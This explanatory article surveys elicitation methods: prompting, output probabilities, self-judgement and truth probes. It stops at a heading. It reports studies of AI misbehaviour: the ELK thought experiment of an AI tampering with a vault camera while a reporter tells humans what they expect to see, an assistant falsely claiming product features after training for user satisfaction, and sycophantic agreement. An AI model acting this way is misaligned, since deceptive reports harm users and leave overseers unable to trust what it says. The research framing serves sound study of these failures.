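# What a Language Model Knows and What It Says: How Elicitation Methods Measure the Gap

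## How a model produces an answer, and why the answer can differ from what it knows

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It answers a question by adding one fragment after another. The text it produces when someone asks in the ordinary way is its stated output. Sometimes that output is wrong or evasive even though a differently worded question brings out the right answer, or a researcher can read the right answer from the numbers inside the model. Latent knowledge is the usual name for information about the world that a model holds but does not state by default. An elicitation method is any procedure for getting at this information, from rewording the question to reading or changing the model's internal state. Researchers disagree about what counts as "holding"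 information, so their methods differ.

### From a question to a token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, process simple factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple".

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "by" can pick up something about "Beats Music". A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

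x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ, called the token's activation or hidden state at that layer. The terms a and m are the contributions of attention and the MLP.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a raw score called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose "Apple" gets a logit of 12, "Google" gets 10 and everything else scores far lower. The logit margin between the two is 2, so "Apple" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "Google", or about 88% against 12%. The program then either takes the top token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. With random drawing,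 this model would answer "Google" about one time in eight, even though it computes the same probabilities each time.

Geva and colleagues found that recall typically takes three steps. Early MLPs add facts about the subject to the activation at its last token ("Music"). Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the prompt's last position. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's activation. To test this, the team blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, which lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The team studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, so this account covers only successful recall.

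Even then, the activations contain far more than the answer. The researchers applied the final scoring matrix to activations at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. For the subject "Iron Man", the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", but any one question needs at most one of these. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining techniques like the logit lens to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

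### What training rewards

The numbers in the matrices and MLPs come from training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence as pretraining on a large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning on curated pairs of instructions and responses, then preference alignment on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse.

In pretraining, the model sees the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training therefore rewards the model for matching the text, even where the writer was mistaken. However, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the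 truth in some domains. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

Later training rewards responses that graders and tests score highly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when unsure.

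Both kinds of training score the text the model produces. Neither compares that text with what the model's activations represent, so training rewards a faithful report only when it matches the training text, the answer key or the rater's opinion.

Models give many wrong answers because they never learned the right ones. These errors involve no gap between what a model knows and what it says, so no elicitation method can recover the right answer. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce some errors even on error-free text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays.

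### Three sources of a gap

A model may fail to recall a fact it has encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that fact, in at least one of two formats. They counted it as known only if the model could answer all four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each test, more than half of the model's gradable responses had to be correct. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When the models could write out reasoning first, the figure fell to 11–12%.

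Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A hundred words of context may also help a model guess. Other results are harder to attribute to definitions or guessing. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models encoded but could not directly recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. Models also did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they only had to pick the answer from a list.

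A model can also lose information between its middle layers and its output. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three possible counts. But the researchers found letter-count information in early and middle layers, and traced the loss to a few late components, mostly the last MLPs, that suppress the correct count. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter Llama model after misleading worked examples in the prompt. Under the logit lens, the right answer led in nearly every case at layers 9 to 11, but in none by layer 14. The figure also fell in the control condition, to 49%, so the misleading examples account for only part of the drop.

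A second source of the gap is imitation. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as its likely author would, and authors are often wrong. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models are better at predicting text, including text that repeats misconceptions. The result shows that a model that predicts text better can give less truthful answers, but it does not by itself show that the larger models had also learned the correct answers. EleutherAI notes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one. Similarly, if a prompt reads as though a confused person wrote it, the best prediction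 is more confused text.

Training can also teach a model to withhold or misstate what it knows. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant in a simulated shop and controlled what it had read about the cheapest product. When that information showed that the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training for user satisfaction and in 67.9% after. The researchers also asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its answer as its internal belief. These beliefs deteriorated much less than the claims did. This "internal belief" is itself an output, obtained with a different question, so the experiment shows two outputs of one model diverging.

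Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, shows how hard it can be to trace a gap to one source. Researchers have usually attributed it to preference alignment. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented models, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. On one test, which asks for an opinion and offers two options, the models sided with the user more than 70% of the time before any fine-tuning. Some of this agreement may therefore come from imitating how people write.

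It is unclear whether a sycophantic model first arrives at the right answer and then drops it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares, layer by layer, trials in which a model resisted a user's wrong opinion with trials in which it gave in. In two smaller models, the difference peaked before the final layer and then shrank, which fits a late override, but in Llama-3.1-70B it grew steadily through the final layer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B never develops a strong preference for the correct answer once the prompt contains the user's opinion. In such a case, the later layers may contain no suppressed answer for a method to find, even if the same model answers correctly when the opinion is absent.

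### The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

The general problem got its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI does it. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and executes one whose predicted footage looks good to a human.

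Some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense, and looks for a way to get it to report the tampering.

They first propose attaching a second output, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Humans would train it on simple situations where they can be confident of the answer, in the hope that it will keep answering honestly when they cannot check.

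But two very different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, for instance, the direct translator searches that record for the diamond. The other, the human simulator, works out what a human would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the actions.

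| Situation | Predicted footage | Can humans label it? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering | Diamond | No | No | Yes |

The training data contain only situations of the first two kinds. The two reporters give the same answers in these situations, so they have the same loss (the error that training minimizes) and the data don't favor either one. If the human labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

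Better labels offer limited help. The vault's operator could supply them, since someone who plans a trick knows more about it than someone watching the video. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough human observer would match those labels too. AI assistants could extend human understanding further, but the same objection applies until the predictor relies on concepts that humans lack. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

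A later ARC post, *ELK prize results*, describes a proposal that exploits a weakness of the human simulator, which must give the same answer whenever the footage is the same, even if the diamond is safe in one world and stolen behind a hacked camera in another. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening, although those answers could still describe it incorrectly.

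Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. They look for methods that work in the worst case, so it is enough that training could produce it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that the gap between the two reporters is now empirical as well as theoretical, citing findings that a model's hidden states can predict whether a statement is true even when the text misleads. Those findings show that the information is present, but not whether training on human judgments yields a translator or a simulator. That question is pressing for chatbots because their raters also reward only what they can see and judge.

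### Probes, contrast pairs, steering and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property such as truth from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results; a high total might mean "true". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, mostly as a way to study grammar. They caution that researchers still need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

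A contrast pair is the same question completed with opposite answers, such as Yes and No. Because the two texts are otherwise identical, any difference between the model's activations on them comes from the answer. Researchers can use such pairs to find a direction in the activations, either with labels for the correct answers or without them, as in contrast-consistent search.

Steering means changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, to see how its output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related intervention, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is evidence that the model used the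 intermediate step of identifying the state. A probe alone could not have provided that evidence.

To compare scores from different methods, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores higher than a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in four of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gave every statement more than 0.8 could still reach 1.

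Each elicitation method defines knowledge differently. For questions and output probabilities, it is what the model will answer under some prompt. For probes, it is what a classifier can read from the model's activations. For contrast-consistent search, it is judgments that are consistent across opposite answers, and for steering, it is information that changes what the model does. A small Llama model can therefore know how many times a letter occurs in a word by one definition but not by another.

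## Knowledge as what the model will answer: prompts, samples and probabilities

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask it. This approach defines knowing a fact as giving the right answer, so a researcher needs only the model's text and perhaps its output probabilities. But the definition is incomplete until the researcher specifies the prompt and the rule that turns the output into an answer, since both can change the result.

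### Seven readings of one question

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia. The model's first token is "Seattle" with probability 0.40, "Olymp" with 0.32 and "The" with 0.20. After "Olymp" it continues with "ia" 95% of the time. After "The" it writes a full sentence, which names Olympia nine times in ten and Seattle otherwise. (These numbers are made up.)

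Greedy decoding, which takes the top token at each step, gives "Seattle". Repeated sampling draws many answers at random and counts them by meaning. About 48% of the samples would name Olympia and 42% Seattle, so the most frequent answer differs from the greedy one.

A researcher can also supply an answer and compute its probability. For an answer y of ℓ tokens after a prompt x, this is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

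Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score low. Length normalisation compensates by taking the ℓ-th root of the probability of an ℓ-token answer, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "Seattle" is one token and scores 0.40 either way. "Olympia" is two tokens and scores 0.32 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30 before normalisation and √0.304 ≈ 0.55 after it.

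In forced choice, the researcher puts the options in the prompt, usually labelled with letters, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when the prompt contains a proposed answer and a question about whether it is correct. The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

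| Reading | Result in the example | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | "Seattle" | Seattle |
| Repeated sampling | Olympia 48%, Seattle 42% | Olympia |
| Probability of the answer | Olympia 0.30, Seattle 0.40 | Seattle |
| Length-normalised probability | Olympia 0.55, Seattle 0.40 | Olympia |
| Forced choice | Olympia 0.62 as option A, 0.46 as option B | Depends on the order |
| P(True) | Olympia 0.71, Seattle 0.58 | Olympia, but accepts both |
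| Stated confidence | "Seattle, 95%" | Seattle |

P(True) can be high for both cities because the model evaluates each one in a separate prompt, and the two probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

Real models can also give different answers to the same question when the prompt changes. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares a prompt that asks for an answer and a stated confidence with one used to measure confidence from token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, the two prompts produced the same option only 73% of the time.

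Even the probability of one fixed answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and computed the length-normalised probability of each answer in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, raising the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so it looks like the better signal if answer probability is measured in the first context, but not if it is measured in the second. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. This is probably because a chat model replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word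 answer gets a low probability however well the model knows it.

### Surface forms and answer labels

Researchers met these problems early, when they began grading models on multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A person picks the whirlpool bath, but a language model divides its probability among all possible strings, and "Bathtub", which is not one of the options, takes much of the probability that belongs to the right idea. Similarly, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

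Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral stub such as "the answer is:".

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | stub)

The score measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so an answer is no longer penalised for being a rare phrase. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with the correction. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, the same three rules gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. No rule was best on both tests, and the choice of rule changed the model's score by more than 20 points on each.

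Labels and worked examples also bias the model's answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 classify film reviews as Positive or Negative after seeing four labelled reviews. Reordering one set of four could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The researchers traced this to the model's bias towards labels that occur often in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training data. When three positive examples preceded a negative one, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of reviews negative.

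To correct for this, they replaced the review with "N/A", which should favour neither label. With one prompt, the model rated "N/A" 61.8% Positive. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If a review gets 55% Positive and 45% Negative, the corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 ≈ 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 ≈ 1.18, so the answer changes to Negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

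The bias can leave the information in the probabilities intact. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability above 50% for most reviews, but a cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly. A model could even answer Yes to every question and still give Yes a higher probability when Yes is right.

Option letters cause a similar problem. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose option D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance. Since D was also the last option, one ordering could not show whether the system preferred the letter or the position. Taking a majority vote over the original order and two others raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, although the system still chose D 20 times. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a correction called PriDe, which estimates the preference for each letter by shuffling the options on a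 few questions, then removes that preference from later answers. Scoring the text of each option avoids the letters but brings back surface-form competition. *GYROval* (2026) reports that scoring the text instead of the letters lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA.

### How much wording matters in newer models

The position of the instruction in a prompt can still matter a great deal for small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on sorting news items by topic and reviews by sentiment. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and test, by 6 to 47 points. The same change made little difference on two reasoning tests. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a single sentence as text to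 continue when the instruction is not next to it, but they did not test this explanation.

Some apparent sensitivity comes from the grading. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering science questions, measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their grading program was looking for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line, and a different grading rule largely restored the scores.

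Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this problem is widespread. They ran seven models on six tests with twelve prompt templates each. When they graded Gemma-2 on the ARC-Challenge science questions by comparing option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

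A model's average score can stay stable across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Human graders in the same study checked a sample of 300 questions, and for 27% of them at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The average is therefore a reliable guide to whether a model is good at science, but not to whether it knows a particular fact.

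Larger models change their answers less often when the answer options are shuffled. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed 0.5–6.2% of the answers of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, compared with 25–30% for small models. The small models switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, as one would expect if they were guessing. *Bits or permutations?* finds that the rate of changed answers varies with accuracy and uncertainty across 41 models.

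Getting the same answer after rewording the question and reordering its options is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a single reply, although a model can also repeat a misconception under every prompt. Answers that change are not always guesses, either. *ABCD* (2026) finds that many models score highest on the difficult test MMLU-Pro when the options keep their published order, and that moving the options even slightly lowers scores substantially. The paper attributes this to positional bias, but models that had seen the published test during training could show the same pattern.

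### Asking a model to judge its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) to find out whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They studied Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters.

They first checked whether the models were calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given a probability of 70% were right 70% of the time. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and calibration, because the models rarely chose it.

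For open questions, the model first sampled an answer. A second prompt then showed the question with that answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A). When the largest model's answers had a P(True) above 50%, they were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. The method worked better on short-answer questions when the prompt also listed five of the model's own sampled answers. Part of that gain may come from repeated sampling, since the list shows which answer occurs most often.

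Most of these models had only been pretrained. Versions trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers flattened their output probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues note that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what humans say. A model that imitates human text could judge most answers well and still give a high P(True) to a popular misconception.

Stated confidence has generally done worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests on MMLU-Pro, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Kim and Kang put ready-made answers into the prompt and found that the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible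 wrong ones.

A high score for self-judgement can also mislead. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model family whose public training data shows which facts the models had seen. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether its own multiple-choice answers were right 80–84% of the time on facts from its training data, but only about 54% of the time on later events. *LUMOS* concludes that self-judgement is reliable on trained content. However, the model had answered 80–83% of the questions on trained facts correctly, so it would have scored almost the same by calling every answer right. On the later events, calling every answer wrong would have scored 56%. These percentages therefore give little sign that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An AUROC would have been more informative, because a constant verdict scores 0.5 however often the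 model is right.

### Correct answers further down the list

A greedy answer ignores every token below the top one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, the source of the Seattle example, that the right answer often ranks just below the top token. They asked nine open models short questions about entities from DBpedia (a database built from Wikipedia), films from IMDB and books from GoodReads, and told the models to say "unsure" if they did not know. They then looked at the k most probable next tokens.

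Hits@k = (questions with a match to the correct answer among the top k tokens) / (all questions)

On DBpedia, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% at k = 1. The main text reports 57.9% at k = 5, but the appendix reports 48.3% for the most popular tenth of entities and less for the others. The score for popular entities was 90.5% at k = 100. Tao and colleagues conclude that models hold far more factual knowledge than their answers show.

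The measure is too loose to support that conclusion. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the correct answer, so "the" matches "Netherlands". The list of 100 tokens is also long enough that a model that knew only that the answer was a country could include about half of the world's countries. Qwen2-1.5B correctly answered 1.2% of the questions about popular DBpedia entities, yet its Hits@100 was 75.3%, higher than that of the much larger Llama-2-70B. Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it measures a separate, internal property. The rankings would also differ if Hits@k mostly counted chance matches.

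Ye and colleagues' data show that a model can pick the right answer without knowing it. They collected questions about events after OLMo 2's training data ended, and discarded any question that one of three models answered correctly even once in eleven free-form attempts. Given a list of options for each remaining question, the models picked the right one 33–44% of the time, and the largest model did best. They can hardly have known these answers, so they must have guessed, perhaps by ruling out implausible options. A correct answer can rank first by probability in the same way.

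One control would be to compare lists for different questions. If "Olympia" is also among the top five tokens for the capital of Oregon, its place on the list for Washington is weak evidence that the model knows Washington's capital. Holtzman and colleagues' correction is based on the same idea, since it measures how much a particular question raises the answer's probability. Tao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

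The second experiment is more convincing because it makes the model give an answer. When the model's top choice was "unsure" or another uninformative token, the procedure removed such tokens, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue from it. For popular DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% in Llama-3-8B, from 11.2% to 23.0% in Llama-3-70B and from 16.5% to 16.7% in Mistral-7B. The option to say "unsure" had hidden about half of the answers that Llama-3-70B could get right, though some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. Even so, 23.0% is far below that model's Hits@100 of 92.1%.

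### Does a self-report use privileged access?

When a person says "I'm not sure I remember", we assume they have noticed something an onlooker cannot see. A model has privileged access in this sense if its reports about itself draw on internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone. P(True) and stated confidence can be accurate without privileged access. A model might give low confidence to a question about an obscure rodeo simply because such questions are hard, and any other model could do the same.

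Kadavath and colleagues tested this with a second score, P(IK), for "I know". They trained each model to predict from a question alone how often it would answer correctly, using 30 sampled answers per question. They then compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. The scores are partly specific to each model, but the difference is only about 6 points.

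Later comparisons also found little self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. When the models saw the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. In another setting, each model predicted its own correctness about as well as the other model did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests can hide a real advantage, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained classifiers on the activations of three models and looked only at questions where one model was right and another wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations then predicted its success about 5% better than another model's did, but they had no advantage in mathematics. This shows that the activations contain some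 private information about factual recall, but not that the model uses it when someone asks how sure it is.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments that seemed to show models reading their own internal states. In one, researchers computed a label for each sentence from the model's activations, showed the model several labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. Models did this well above chance, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did about as well using only the input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before its first layer. In a related experiment, the labels recorded how strongly a model's activations favoured a remembered fact over a contradicting claim in the prompt. Gemma 3-27B predicted its own label correctly 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the embeddings of two names from the question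 reached 57%.

They also tested the models on labels that depended on the activations but matched no obvious property of the text. To make these labels, they shuffled the original ones, trained a classifier to predict the shuffled labels from the activations, and used its outputs. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have got by always giving the most common label. This failure is weaker evidence than the first result, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system that can read its own activations.

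Another experiment had asked models whether someone had altered their activations by steering. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B often reported tampering in these trials too. When it had to choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, it performed near chance. It may have detected an anomaly without being able to identify the source.

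Singh and colleagues add that privileged access would still not amount to introspection. Everything a language model outputs depends on its activations, but nobody calls it introspection when a model judges whether a film review is positive. In their sense, introspection requires a separate process that takes the model's own computation as input, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot show that such a process exists. The results do not rule one out in other models or after special training, but they mean that a model's "I don't know" needs to be checked against the facts like any other output and has no special authority about what its activations contain.

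## Knowledge as what can be read from activations: trained probes

If a model's reports about itself have no special authority, a researcher can examine its activations instead. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person who is thinking about a claim believes it. On this approach, a model knows whether statements of some kind are true if a probe that receives only the model's activations can separate the true ones from the false ones, including statements unlike those the probe was trained on. Supervised probing trains the probe on correctly labeled examples. The labels are the method's main weakness, because they bring in knowledge from outside the model.

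### How to train a probe

The researcher first needs statements labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made most of theirs from tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row, chosen at random, gave the false one "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They had ChatGPT write the rest, which were scientific facts and their opposites. The full set had 6,084 statements, about half of them true.

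The researcher then runs the model on each statement and records the activation of one token at one layer. The token has to come late in the statement, since at "Hydrogen" the model has not yet processed "34". To find a good position, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same text about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to label it true, so they used the activation of the full stop, at layer 15. The best layer varies with the property as well as the model. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for three properties of user requests. They chose the layer for each using a validation set, labelled examples kept out of both training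 and the final test, and selected layers 7, 14 and 16 of 32.

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns an activation x into a probability:

P(true | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w contains one weight for each number in x, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, x = (0.8, 0.3), with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability 0.86. Training chooses w and b to minimise

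Σᵢ log(1 + e^−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If the statement in the example is true, it adds 0.15 to the sum; if it is false, it adds 1.95. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, a probe with the 4,096 weights typical of a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters could fit almost any labels for a few hundred statements, even random ones.

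Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler probe that needs no such search. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

A statement scores high if its activation points along θ. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the training examples, and its direction may tilt to avoid interference from another feature. The difference in means does not tilt this way, but it classified statements about as well as logistic regression in the larger LLaMA-2 models. Testing whether the model itself uses either direction requires steering experiments.

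Finally, the researcher tests the probe on a new topic. Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not score well by learning patterns specific to one topic, such as which countries appear most often in true statements about cities.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. On held-out topics, its average accuracy at each model's best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. For LLaMA-2-7b, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When they gave OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether a statement was true, it scored only 54%.

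They had expected the activations to carry this information because it helps a model predict text. For example, a writer who has just stated that the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception, but would have less reason to do so after a true statement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer model, using training data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later developed a linear separation between true and false statements, which improved its predictions. Training on text alone can therefore produce a truth direction, at least if true and false statements are grouped this way in the text.

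But true statements are usually also more probable as text, so a probe could be measuring plausibility. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". For statements containing "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained a probe to tell probable endings from improbable ones in text that made no factual claims. This probe separated true statements from false ones well where truth and probability coincide, but did worse than chance on some sets where they conflict.

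Their truth probes generalised much further. When trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, probes correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words, in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Shared vocabulary cannot explain this, and plausibility does not explain it well. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell from such data whether a model represents what is true or what people commonly believe.

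### The negation test

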